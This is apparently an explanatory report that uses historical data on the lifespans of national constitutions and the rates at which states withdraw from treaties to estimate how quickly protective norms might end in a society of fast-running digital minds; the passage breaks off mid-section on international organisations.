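# How long constitutions, treaties and legal rules last, and what that implies for societies of fast-running digital minds

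## The argument from historical lifespans, and how a lifespan is measured

Scholars of politics and law have measured how long national constitutions, treaties and legal rules last. These measurements bear on how long laws might last in a society of digital minds, which are AI systems or emulations of human brains that run on computer hardware. Such minds might think far faster than people do. If their society changed its laws as often as human societies have, counting in years as the minds experience them, a law that protects humans could be gone very soon by the human calendar.

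The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, make this argument briefly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a long list of claims. They argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations (the taking of a group's property without its consent or adequate payment) continue at their historical intervals, but those intervals pass at the speed of digital minds, a person would have to survive an implausibly large number of upheavals in a normal lifespan. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

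Bostrom and Shulman do not say how often wars or revolutions typically occur, how fast the digital minds run, or how many upheavals would be too many. The form of the work may partly explain these omissions. They put the propositions forward "very tentatively", and a reply under *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the text as a working outline left over from an abandoned book. The reply uses "we" and apparently comes from one of the two.

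Historical data can fill part of the gap. Scholars have dated the beginning and end of constitutions, the withdrawal of states from treaties and the overruling of court precedents. The protections that Bostrom and Shulman have in mind would consist largely of constitutional clauses, treaty terms and legal rules that secure people's lives, property or rights. This report calls these protective norms, and we can look up how long they last. The end of such a norm is not itself a war or a confiscation, and a country can replace its constitution without hurting anyone. Expropriation is harder to count, though the economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson have used numerical estimates to debate whether emulated minds would expropriate humans.

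An earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), gives some reasons to expect upheavals to come at the pace of digital minds. They point out that software copies itself quickly and exactly, so population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one human lifetime. Hardware owners would have an economic motive to erase "obsolete" minds often and replace them with newer ones. Under ordinary democratic rules, digital minds would soon form a huge majority and control transfer payments and the system of property rights. Shulman and Bostrom see the practical problem as maintaining a policy that protects humans when they are "outnumbered and outpaced".

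Bostrom and Shulman also think the problem may have a solution. They suggest that AI could make institutions extremely stable, for instance through "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* adds that digital people need not age or die, and that whoever controls their virtual environment could program it to block a change of government or to return to an earlier state. Such a regime, good or bad, might outlast any human one. The proposition about upheavals is therefore best read as a warning of what happens if historical frequencies carry over, an outcome Bostrom and Shulman want people to prevent.

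### Subjective time and the speed-up factor

A subjective year is a year as a digital mind experiences it. Bostrom and Shulman take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of computation, so running the same computation in half the time gives the mind the same quantity and quality of experience. The speed-up factor, k, is the number of subjective years a digital mind lives through in one calendar year. At k = 1 the mind experiences time at the same rate as humans, and at k = 1,000 it lives through a subjective year in about nine hours.

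Nobody has measured k, because no human-like digital mind exists, so writers assume a value. Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that, with "a sufficient supply of hardware", digital minds with human-like capabilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. They reason that computer clocks tick in gigahertz, millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and that signals can travel much faster in machines than along nerves. These comparisons suggest what hardware might permit, but they don't give k directly, because one step of thought could take a great many clock ticks.

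That condition matters because speed costs money. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of extra speed to be close to proportional at first and to rise more steeply as speeds approach the limits of technology. In the proportional range, the hardware that runs one mind at k = 1,000 could instead run roughly a thousand minds at human speed. A digital society would have to choose between faster minds and more minds, and the hardware wouldn't force it to choose speed. Cold Takes assumes that digital people could run thousands or millions of times faster than humans, but notes that they could also slow down to save money.

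Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a much lower figure. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects powerful AI to absorb information and generate actions at "roughly 10–100x human speed", perhaps limited by the response time of the physical world or of other software. He is describing how fast a system works, which need not match how many years it experiences. The assumed values of k therefore range from 10 to the millions, and any conclusion that depends on k is subject to that uncertainty.

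Existing measurements of AI systems cover something different, the time taken to complete a task. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) gave 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations to GLM 5.2, a model with publicly available weights. They compared its hours with a human expert's on the tasks where a second AI model judged its result at least as good as the expert's. Software developers took 3.67 hours on average and GLM 5.2 took 0.43. For lawyers the figures were 1.31 and 0.38, and for production supervisors 9.04 and 0.64. The model was therefore about 3 to 14 times as fast, depending on the occupation. The comparison leaves out the time people spend reviewing the output, coordinating with one another and adopting the system.

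Reviewing turns out to swallow most of the gain. The tasks come from GDPval, a benchmark built by the AI company OpenAI, and Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had already done the sum for an older model, GPT-5. Experts needed 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, which works out at about 4.5 minutes. But an expert then needed 109 minutes to check the result, and GPT-5 beat the human's work only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is

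4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

and the speed-up shrinks from 90 to 1.12. Allowing repeated attempts before the expert steps in raises it to 1.39. OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT-5.2*, put a later model at more than 11 times expert speed, again before any human oversight. The answer depends heavily on when one stops the clock.

These numbers measure how quickly a system finishes a document or a spreadsheet. They are not speed-up factors for a society, and they don't show whether the system experiences time at all. The GDPval tasks are also fully specified in advance, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that requires communication between people, which is almost all of what making or breaking a constitution involves. The figure of 1.12 is not an upper limit on k either, because the 109 minutes of checking would also shrink in a society where the reviewers were digital.

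### Ten invented charters

To apply any value of k, one first needs a lifespan to convert, and measuring lifespans is less simple than subtracting one date from another. Suppose that ten towns adopt charters in the same year and a historian examines them a century later. Eight charters have ended, at the ages of 2, 5, 8, 12, 18, 20, 35 and 60. Two are still in force. (The towns are imaginary.)

The *survival curve*, S(t), shows the share of charters still in force at age t, in years. Here it starts at 1 and falls to 0.7 after ten years, 0.4 after twenty, 0.3 after forty and 0.2 after sixty, where it stays for the rest of the century. S(t) is also an estimate of the chance that a new charter of the same kind will survive t years.

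The *median* lifespan is the age by which half the charters have ended. The fifth ended at 18 and the sixth at 20, so the median is conventionally the midpoint, 19. The ten ages add up to 360 years, which gives a *mean* of 36, but this is a minimum because two charters are still running. If those two eventually reach 200 and 300 years, the mean becomes 66 while the median stays at 19. One writer could therefore report a typical lifespan of 19 years and another an average of 66 for the same ten towns.

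The two survivors are *right-censored*, meaning that we don't yet know their final lifespans. Leaving them out makes charters look more fragile than they are, with a mean lifespan of 20 years and a median of 15 for the remaining eight. Treating the survivors as if they had ended at 100 years also biases the mean downwards. It is better to count the years each survivor has lasted so far and assume nothing about how much longer it will last.

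Censoring is harder to handle when institutions begin at different dates, as real ones do. Suppose there is an eleventh town, whose charter is ten years old and still in force. It is counted at ages 2, 5 and 8, when it was at risk of ending, but not at age 12, which it has not reached. Eight of the eleven charters survive past age 8, and six of the seven observed beyond age 10 survive past age 12, so the estimated probability of surviving past age 12 is 8/11 × 6/7, or about 0.62. This calculation, called the Kaplan–Meier method, uses the records of young institutions without treating them as having failed.

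The *hazard rate* is the chance that an institution which has reached a given age ends in the following year. Six of the original ten charters reached age 18 and one ended then, so the hazard at 18 is one in six, not one in ten. With only ten cases, yearly rates vary too much to be useful, so it helps to pool them. In their first twenty years, the charters spent a combined 145 years in force and six ended, a rate of about 4.1% a year. After that, the survivors spent a combined 215 years in force and two ended, or about 0.9% a year.

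So the hazard in the example falls with age. Charters may grow stronger as people get used to them, or the weak ones may have failed early and left the strong ones behind. We can't tell which from the ages alone. Either way, a single constant rate would describe these charters badly. A constant hazard with a 19-year median is about 3.6% a year, which would leave fewer than 3 charters in 100 standing after a century, while the actual share is 2 in 10.

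All these ages depend on what counts as an ending. A *formal end* is a replacement, repeal, withdrawal or overruling, and it usually leaves a dated document. Loss of practical effect may come earlier, later or not at all. Suppose the town whose charter lasted 60 years had ignored it from year 25, and the charter that ended at age 8 was replaced by a near copy that remained in force until year 30. If the historian counts these two charters' ages up to the point where their rules lost practical effect, the median for the ten towns rises from 19 to 22.5 years. A person who relies on a protective norm cares about its effect, but formal ends are much easier to find in an archive, so a measured lifespan may be a poor guide to how long anyone was protected.

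### From subjective years to calendar time

Now let the people who adopt, obey and abolish the charters be digital minds with speed-up factor k. During T calendar years they live through kT subjective years. Suppose that their institutions fail as often per subjective year as human institutions have failed per human year. Applying the historical rate in this way is called *rescaling* here, and it gives a short formula:

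chance of surviving T calendar years = S(kT).

Rescaling compresses the survival curve along the time axis but keeps its shape. It divides the median and mean lifespans by k and multiplies the hazard per calendar year by k.

The 19 years used for the imaginary towns is also the median lifespan often given for national constitutions since 1789. The table converts this figure for the fast society, and its last column shows how many spans of 19 subjective years fit into an 80-year human life.

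| Speed-up factor k | One subjective year takes | A 19-year median becomes | 19-year spans in an 80-year human life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 19 years | 4 |
| 10 | 37 days | 1.9 years | 42 |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 69 days | 420 |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 7 days | 4,200 |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 17 hours | 42,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 10 minutes | 4.2 million |

This quantifies the "implausibly large number of upheavals", at least for one kind of event. Even at k = 10, the bottom of Amodei's range, a person would live through 42 spans, each long enough for half of all new constitutions to end. At the thousandfold speed that Shulman and Bostrom treat as a lower bound, half of new constitutions would end within a week.

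The formula needs adjusting if a protective norm is already old when the fast minds arrive. The chance that a norm of age a lasts another T calendar years is S(a + kT)/S(a). In the invented towns, a new charter has a 0.3 chance of lasting 40 years, while one that has already lasted 20 years has a 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 chance of lasting 40 more. At k = 1,000, those 40 years pass in about 15 calendar days, and the older charter is still more likely to last through them.

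The other complication is that the historical record covers very little calendar time for a fast society. At k = 1,000, a century of data covers 37 calendar days. Estimating whether a protection would last one calendar year requires S(1,000), the share of institutions that survive a thousand years, and a record that begins in 1789 has no constitution even a quarter of that age. Converting a median uses only the well-documented part of the curve, but claims about whether anything would survive for a human lifetime require extrapolation. The results can differ greatly depending on whether the hazard keeps falling with age or levels off.

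Finally, rescaling to S(kT) assumes that every cause of institutional change speeds up by the same factor k. Elections, lawsuits, wars, bad harvests and generational changes of leadership would all have to happen k times as often in calendar time. At k = 1,000, a four-year war would have to be over in about 35 hours, including the time needed to build the weapons and move them to the front. If some of these causes still run at human or physical speed, the hazard rises by less than a factor of k and the lifespans in the table are too short.

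## National constitutions since 1789

The 19-year median comes from a census of national constitutions that political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and law professor Tom Ginsburg compiled in the 2000s. They tried to date every constitution that an independent state had adopted since 1789, when the United States Constitution took effect. Elkins and Ginsburg still update the census as part of the Comparative Constitutions Project, which also collects the texts. When a constitution ends, any protective norms in it usually lose their constitutional force unless the next constitution repeats them.

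### What the census counts

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, treat a document, or a set of documents, as a constitution if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. It goes by the name of "Constitution", "Fundamental Law" or "Basic Law".
2. It contains provisions that make it the highest law, either by entrenching it (making it harder to change than an ordinary law) or by limiting future laws.
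3. It changes the basic pattern of authority by establishing or suspending an executive or a legislature.

About 90% of the material qualifies as a constitution by name alone. The other conditions cover awkward cases such as Saudi Arabia, where the Quran is the highest law and there is no formal constitution. Three royal decrees of 1992 set out the country's system of government, so they count as its constitution. The 2007 paper left out the United Kingdom, but the Comparative Constitutions Project's *The Constitutional Chronology* now includes a set of British statutes, using a definition from University College London's Constitution Unit.

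The census covers only written constitutions. Court rulings, electoral laws and unwritten conventions also shape how a country works, but Elkins and colleagues found it too hard to say where these begin and end. A written text has dates, but its end date shows only when it formally ended, and it may have lost practical effect earlier.

A constitution's recorded life begins when a country brings it in, whether it is new, interim or reinstated. It ends when another constitution replaces it or the government formally suspends it. An amendment doesn't end it. A change counts as an amendment if it follows the constitution's own rules for amendment, and as a replacement if it bypasses them. By this test the United States Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, because the delegates in Philadelphia ignored both their instructions and the amendment procedure in the Articles.

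This rule is clear but can give odd results. South Korea has completely overhauled its constitution several times by formal amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Including interim constitutions also affects the results, since some are meant to be short-lived. The census records only the last event of each calendar year, so it misses a handful of constitutions that began and ended within the same year.

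Elkins and colleagues found 792 constitutional systems. By the end of 2006, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and later replaced, and 192 were still in force.

Version 6.0 of the chronology, released in 2026, extends the record through 2025. In *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*, the Comparative Constitutions Project lists the additions: new constitutions for Tunisia (2022), Gabon (2024), Togo (2024) and Guinea (2025), Syria's interim charter and the suspension of its constitution (both 2025), and 74 amendments. The project did not give a new total to compare with 792.

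Guinea, under a military regime, was the only country where a constitution-making process produced a new constitution in 2025, according to Oancea (2026) in *A Year in Constitution-Building*, a review for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. Attempts in The Gambia and Ecuador failed, and Haiti's transitional government dropped its plan for a new text. Syria's leaders signed a constitutional declaration that set a five-year transitional period. If they keep to that timetable, the census will include another short-lived constitution, though one designed to be temporary. Kazakhstan may be the next country to replace its constitution. Its voters approved a new one on 15 March 2026 with about 87% in favour, and HeinOnline's *Tracking Constitutional Change Around the World* (2026) gives 1 July as the date for it to take full effect. That would end the 1995 constitution after about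 31 years.

Few constitutions ended in 2025 by historical standards. The 2007 paper's statistical analysis covers 12,454 yearly observations and 571 replacements, or about 46 per 1,000 constitutions a year. With some 190 constitutions in force, that rate would produce about nine endings a year, whereas 2025 had two, in Guinea and Syria. One year isn't much evidence of a trend, and the historical rate is an average over more than two centuries that included decolonisation and two world wars.

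### How long constitutions last

Half of all constitutions end by age 18, according to the survival curve that Elkins and colleagues estimated in 2007. About 7% end before age two, and 19% survive to age 50. The curve accounts for constitutions that were still in force when the data ended (right-censoring). Elsewhere, the same paper gives the share surviving to age 50 as 25% and doesn't explain the difference. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, gives a slightly higher median lifespan of 19 years.

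The average lifespan of a constitution differs greatly by region. In the 2007 paper, the mean is 10.2 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America, 19 in Asia and 32 in Western Europe. Almost a third of all constitutions come from Latin America. In Africa and Latin America, 15% of constitutions failed within their first year.

Brian Christopher Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, used the project's later data and got higher figures of 15 years for Latin America and the Caribbean, 43 for Western Europe with the United States and Canada, and 52 for Oceania. He averaged observed ages, and constitutions still in force have aged nearly two more decades since 2006. He also counted the British constitution as a single item dating from 1689, which makes it 336 years old. Without it, the mean for his Western group of 95 constitutions would fall from 43 to about 40.

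A few countries account for a disproportionate share of the world's constitutions. By the 2007 count, the Dominican Republic had written 29 since 1844 and Haiti 24, together about 7% of the total. Any average over constitutions therefore gives extra weight to countries that replace them often. Suppose one country keeps the same constitution for a century while its neighbour writes a new one every five years. Between them they have 21 constitutions with a mean lifespan of 9.5 years, yet at any given moment one of the two countries is governed by a constitution that lasts 100 years. The figure of 18 or 19 years describes newly written constitutions, not how long a typical country's constitution will last from today.

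Elkins and colleagues estimate that the average citizen outside North America and Western Europe should expect to live under six or seven constitutions. Most people survive a change of constitution, so such changes are on average much milder than the upheavals that Bostrom and Shulman have in mind.

### Why other figures circulate

Other published averages for the lifespan of constitutions include 8, 9, 15, 16 and 17 years. Nearly all of these figures trace back to the same three researchers.

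In an early draft of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006) counted 736 constitutions and reported a mean lifespan of 14.9 years and a median of 8. In April 2007, when the collection had about 760 constitutions, Ginsburg gave an average of 16 years in the University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions*. The full paper, from July 2007, covered 792 constitutions and reported a mean of 17 years.

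A likely explanation for the median's jump from 8 to 18 years is that the draft took the middle of the ages observed so far. Dozens of states wrote new constitutions around 1990, and in 2005 these were about 15 years old and still in force. Treating that age as a final lifespan would pull the median down, an error that the survival curve avoids. The growth of the collection can't explain the jump, since the researchers added fewer than 60 constitutions in between.

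The mean of 17 probably has the same flaw. Lifespans have a long tail, so the mean should be well above the median, but here it is a year below. The survival curve allows a rough check, because the area under it equals the mean lifespan. If we join the reported points (93% left at age 2, 50% at 18 and 19% at 50) with straight lines, the first fifty years alone contribute about 24 years to the mean, and constitutions that last longer would raise it further. So 17 looks like an average of the ages reached so far. It is a fair description of the historical record but too low as a forecast for a new constitution.

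The remaining figure, 9 years, comes from Cambridge University Press's description of Elkins and colleagues' *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), which includes the sentence "Yet only half live more than nine years." The Cline Center at the University of Illinois prints the same description with "nineteen" in place of "nine", and Jones also cites the book for a predicted lifespan of 19 years. The publisher's "nine" is almost certainly a misprint, but people are likely to copy it because it appears on the page for the standard work on the subject.

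### The risk at each age

A median lifespan doesn't show whether constitutions become more or less likely to be replaced as they age. A text may become outdated as society changes. Germany's 1871 constitution, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. But people also build careers and organisations around a constitution, which gives them reasons to defend it.

The evidence on how the hazard rate changes with age is less settled than the evidence on the median. In the 2006 draft, the hazard rate peaks in the early forties and again at around 140 years, though very few constitutions have lasted long enough to provide evidence for the second peak. In the 2007 paper, the peaks are at about 10 and 35 years. *Are Constitutions like Marriage* (2009), an I-CONnect blog post by Elkins that quotes chapter six of the book, reports a single peak of about 27 per 1,000 a year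 at age 15, followed by a steady fall to about 20 per 1,000 at age 50. Elkins compares this with divorce among Norwegian couples who married in 1980, which peaked at 22 per 1,000 in the sixth year. The peaks have moved by decades each time the researchers revised their data and methods, so it would be unwise to base an argument on where they fall. The decline after the early decades is better supported. Elkins and colleagues tested it in 2007 and concluded that a falling hazard was the main effect of age, but they also thought that constitutions hardly begin to "crystallize" before they are almost fifty.

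The level of the hazard in the book is harder to square with the 19-year median. If the hazard were 27 per 1,000 at every age, the median would be

ln 2 / 0.027 ≈ 26 years.

The hazard peaks at age 27, so it is lower at all other ages and the median should be even later. At least 59% of constitutions should reach age 19, but the reported figure is 50%.

The 2009 post doesn't mention the median, and the two published descriptions of the book don't mention the hazard, so none of them reconciles the figures. One guess is that the hazard estimate treated suspensions differently from replacements. Another is that smoothing flattened a high rate in the first years. A third is that one of the figures describes a constitution with average risk factors, since Jones calls the 19 years a prediction and contrasts it with observed data.

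It is safest to treat the hazard of a fairly young constitution as uncertain, between about 27 and 46 per 1,000 a year. The upper figure is the pooled rate from the 2007 paper. The two differ by a factor of 1.7, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the speed-up factor k. The share of constitutions that survive to age 50 is also uncertain. If 19% survive, the average hazard between ages 18 and 50 is about 30 per 1,000 a year, and if 25% survive, it is about 21. This difference has little effect over a few decades, but the effect grows with each further century of extrapolation.

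In 2025 the American constitution was 236 years old and Norway's, adopted in 1814, was 211. Old constitutions can still be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years. Jones lists the constitutions in force in 72 countries of Western Europe, North America, Oceania, Latin America and the Caribbean. Only twelve are more than a century old, including Britain's, whose starting date is debatable. Elkins and colleagues declined to describe how a constitution's risk of ending changes after age 50 because their samples were too small. Any estimate of a constitution's chances at 300 or 1,000 years rests on about a dozen documents, mostly from rich and stable countries.

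### Why constitutions end

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to an executive who wants more power than the constitution allows. A president facing a term limit can obey it, remove it within the constitution by amendment or court reinterpretation, or act outside the constitution by suspending or replacing it. His choice depends on how strongly he expects others to resist and how hard the constitution is to amend.

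Resistance is hard to organise because nobody wants to confront a president alone. A written constitution helps by defining what counts as a violation, so citizens and rival politicians can expect one another to object at the same point. This works best when people know the text and regard it as legitimate. This reasoning led to the prediction that constitutions would last longer if the public took part in making them.

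Three responses to presidential term limits in Latin America illustrate the model. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from standing for re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and introduced another. In the 1990s and after, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted to stay in office persuaded legislators to amend the term limits, and their constitutions survived. In Mexico, no president has successfully broken the single-term limit in the 1917 constitution, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to the document's enormous legitimacy.

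To test the model on the whole census, they estimated how a number of risk factors change the hazard. Their Weibull model assumes that the baseline hazard rises or falls smoothly with age and that each factor multiplies it:

hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × hazard ratio.

A ratio above 1 means constitutions end sooner, and a ratio below 1 means they last longer. The table gives some results from the model that includes all the factors.

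| Risk factor | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Coup, in the same year or the two years before | 2.21 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the past five years | 1.12 |
| Each point of movement towards autocracy on a standard scale | 1.09 |
| Change of leader without a coup | 0.83 |
| A court with power to review laws against the constitution | 0.57 |

If a constitution has a baseline hazard of 27 per 1,000 a year, a coup raises this to about 60 per 1,000 for three years. The chance that the constitution ends in those three years rises from about 8% to 17%, so it is still much more likely to survive than not. If three neighbours had also recently written new constitutions, the hazard ratios would multiply to 2.21 × 1.12³, or about 3.1. Elkins and colleagues suggest that constitution-makers copy one another, and mention that Hugo Chávez credited Colombia's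 reform of 1990–91 as an inspiration for Venezuela's 1999 constitution.

The study had predicted that an ordinary change of leader would endanger a constitution, but the estimate points weakly the other way. It had also predicted that long, detailed constitutions would be less durable than short ones, but they were slightly more durable. Public ratification was associated with longer life only in democracies, which makes sense if referendums under dictators don't confer much legitimacy.

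Ease of amendment has the largest effect on how long a constitution lasts. A country in turmoil may produce both amendments and replacements, so Elkins and colleagues couldn't measure ease of amendment just by counting amendments. They first estimated how much each type of procedure (the size of the required majority, the number of bodies that must agree) changes the likelihood of an amendment in a given year. They then used the procedures alone to predict how easy each constitution is to amend. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting to age 50, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. These chances correspond to yearly hazards of about 7 and 40 per 1,000.

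The United States looks like an exception, because its constitution is the oldest of its kind even though amendments need the approval of three-quarters of the states. Elkins and colleagues answer that judicial interpretation can partly substitute for amendment, and that American judges have adapted the vague eighteenth-century text to modern conditions. This fits the low hazard ratio for constitutional review. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because nearly any old constitution must have adapted through either amendment or interpretation.

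These numbers may not reflect cause and effect, because nobody assigned amendment rules to countries at random. Politicians who trust each other may choose flexible rules and also have little reason to replace their constitution. If so, copying the rules into a country whose politicians distrust each other would achieve much less than the gap between 70% and 13% suggests. Similarly, a general may stage a coup in order to replace the constitution, so the ratio of 2.21 doesn't show how long the constitution would have lasted had the coup failed. Many of the variables also had gaps, which the authors filled with averages for the year, and they warn that this makes weak results look more certain than they are. Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015), in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, added geography, ethnic and linguistic diversity and historical legacies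 to the model, arguing that researchers knew little about how such long-term factors affect endurance.

Part of the measured benefit of easy amendment also comes from how a constitution's lifespan is defined. Suppose that two presidents abolish the same term limit. One uses a simple amendment procedure, and his country's constitution continues to age. The other faces an impossible amendment procedure, so he replaces the constitution and its age resets to zero. The same political change is recorded as an amendment in one country and a new constitution in the other. Someone whose safety depends on a particular clause may be no better off under the flexible constitution.

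### How much a replacement changes

A new constitution typically keeps much of the old one. Elkins and colleagues coded the texts on 92 attributes and compared each version with the one before. A replacement correlates with its predecessor at 0.53, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A constitution amended during a year correlates with its earlier version at 0.98. In most cases, then, replacement changes a constitution more than amendment does, though South Korea and Afghanistan are exceptions.

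The 0.53 is a correlation, not the share of clauses that survive. Some of the similarity it measures may not be inherited, because constitutions everywhere tend to have a legislature, an executive and some list of rights. Estimating how much is inherited would require comparing 0.53 with the correlation between two constitutions from unrelated countries. The figure is also an average over all kinds of provisions, so rules on the number of legislative chambers might persist through every replacement while guarantees of property are added and removed, or the reverse.

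Only about half of replacements take effect within three years of a regime transition, which Elkins and colleagues define as a move of three or more points on a standard scale of democracy. The Dominican Republic went through its 29 constitutions under consistently authoritarian government. Chile, by contrast, kept the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's regime wrote in 1980, with considerable amendments, through its return to democracy. Counting constitutional endings therefore overstates the number of political upheavals and misses some important ones.

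Amendments may be the more worrying part of the record for protective norms. Oancea found that anti-democratic actors drove the overwhelming majority of constitutional amendments adopted in 2025. Cambodia's ruling party removed a long-standing constitutional ban on revoking citizenship and left the matter to ordinary law. Hungary's constitution now allows the government to suspend the nationality of some dual citizens. Each country changed a protection that people had relied on, but changing one or two provisions barely affects a comparison across 92 attributes. The chronology lists these changes as amendments, and both constitutions remain in force.

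## Treaties: withdrawals and broken alliances

While a new constitution replaces the old one for the whole country at once, a treaty can end for one state and continue among the others. How long a treaty lasts can therefore differ from how long a particular state stays in it. People who rely on a treaty for protection usually care more about how long their own government stays, because if it withdraws, the continued membership of other governments hardly helps them.

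### The lawful ways out

States are expected to keep their treaties under international law, but they have several ways to leave them. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes the simplest, a withdrawal clause, which most modern treaties contain. The departing state usually only has to give advance notice, and few clauses require a reason. A treaty may also expire after a fixed term, or the parties may agree to end or replace it.

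A serious violation can also allow the other parties to suspend or end a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a party commits a *material breach* if it repudiates a treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The treaty stays in force unless the other parties all agree to suspend or terminate it, either with the offender alone or among all parties.

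Some withdrawal clauses let a state leave a treaty at any time, while others let it leave only after some years or at fixed intervals. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side leave if it judged that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the victims of war, are much stricter. A withdrawal normally takes effect after a year, but a state at war must keep to the conventions until it has made peace and has released and repatriated the people they protect, so it can't leave when it would most like to. Notice periods run in calendar time, so a society of digital minds that kept a one-year notice period at k = 1,000 would wait a thousand subjective years to leave.

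The Vienna Convention presumes that states can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. States under enough pressure have left such treaties anyway. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization (WHO), and Indonesia later left the United Nations in 1965. They returned within a few years and accepted the organisations' tactful position that they had only been absent. Some paid part of the dues they had missed.

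A state that lawfully withdraws from a treaty is in a better position than one that stays and breaks it, because the other members can't retaliate by suspending their own obligations towards the state that left. That state still has to answer for any violations it committed before it withdrew. If a treaty has only two parties, one withdrawal ends it, which is a poor arrangement for a weak people whose treaty partner is a powerful state.

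### How often states leave

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt collected the ratifications and withdrawals recorded in the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's public register, for 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. Only 572 of the withdrawals were *unilateral exits*, in which one state leaves while other parties remain.

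Most of the other 858 exits were administrative. When the World Trade Organization replaced the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, states left one and joined the other. Greece dropped several economic agreements when it joined the European Economic Community in 1981, because the Community already belonged to them. Any state that ratifies the International Labour Organization's Convention 138, on the minimum working age, automatically leaves nine older conventions. Exits like these remove little protection, and sometimes the new treaty is stronger.

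Helfer had made an earlier count, which looks quite different at first sight.

| | Helfer | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1945–2004 | 1945–2010 |
| Ratifications | 32,021 | 74,255 |
| Withdrawals of all kinds | 1,547 | 1,430 |
| Unilateral exits | not counted separately | 572 |
| Withdrawals per 100 ratifications | 4.8 | 1.9 |

The two totals for withdrawals are within about 8% of each other, even though Helfer also searched the archives of the Council of Europe and the International Labour Organization. The totals for ratifications differ much more. Schmidt counts every act by which a state becomes a party, including accession, acceptance and the succession of a new state to an old state's treaties. The dataset also includes amendments to existing treaties and covers six more years. Helfer probably used a narrower definition of ratification. A writer could therefore cite a respectable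 source for saying either that states withdraw from almost 5% of the treaties they ratify or that they unilaterally leave fewer than 1%.

Neither percentage is an annual rate. To get one, we need to know how many years each state spent in each treaty, which Schmidt doesn't report. If ratifications had come at a steady pace over the 66 years, the average membership would have been under observation for 33 years. Treaty-making sped up, so the true figure is lower. Assuming 25 years gives

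572 / (74,255 × 25) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03% a year. With 15 years instead, the rate would be 0.05%.

Helfer's data don't require this assumption. For each five-year period, he divides withdrawals by all the ratifications registered since 1945. In ten of the twelve periods this rate is between 0.5% and 1.3%, or roughly 0.1–0.3% a year. In the other two it is 2.2% and 4.9%. These are probably the earliest periods, when few ratifications had accumulated, because Helfer describes the rate as fairly constant over the following fifty years.

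This rate covers withdrawals of every kind. In Schmidt's data, 40% of withdrawals are unilateral, and if the same share applies to Helfer's, the unilateral rate is about 0.04–0.1% a year. This estimate is better than 0.03% because its denominator comes from records, although the 40% comes from a different dataset. Together, the two estimates imply that a state unilaterally leaves a given treaty about once in every 1,000 to 3,000 years of membership, far less often than national constitutions end.

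Schmidt puts the average treaty at about 25 members. At a withdrawal rate of 0.03% a year, any one member has a 3% chance of leaving within a century, but the chance that at least one leaves is a little over half. If a treaty protects a country's own residents, they need to know how likely their own government is to leave. If it bans a weapon that any single state could use against everybody, one exit may defeat its purpose.

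Exit rates also vary by subject. Schmidt lists 222 unilateral exits, counting only the first from each treaty. There were about 19 for every 100 human rights treaties, 12 for every 100 economic treaties, 9 for environmental treaties and 4 for security treaties. The high rate for human rights treaties is discouraging, because they are the closest of these to the protective norms that concern us here. Schmidt's theory suggests that other members have less reason to retaliate when a state leaves a human rights treaty, because the exit mostly harms that state's own people. When a state leaves a trade agreement, the other members lose business.

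Leaving a treaty seems to do a state little harm. Schmidt compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it, before and after the exit. Over the next seven years, the members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties that the departing state already belonged to. For a typical treaty, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. States outside the treaty didn't react. A penalty of this size might deter an undecided government, but not one with a strong reason to leave.

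### When members leave an organisation

Many treaties create an organisation with a secretariat and regular meetings. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied whether these organisations survive when members leave, using data on 532 of them from 1815 to 2014. They count an organisation as dead if it falls below three members, closes its secretariat or goes ten years without a plenary meeting, but not if it merges with another or hands over to a successor.

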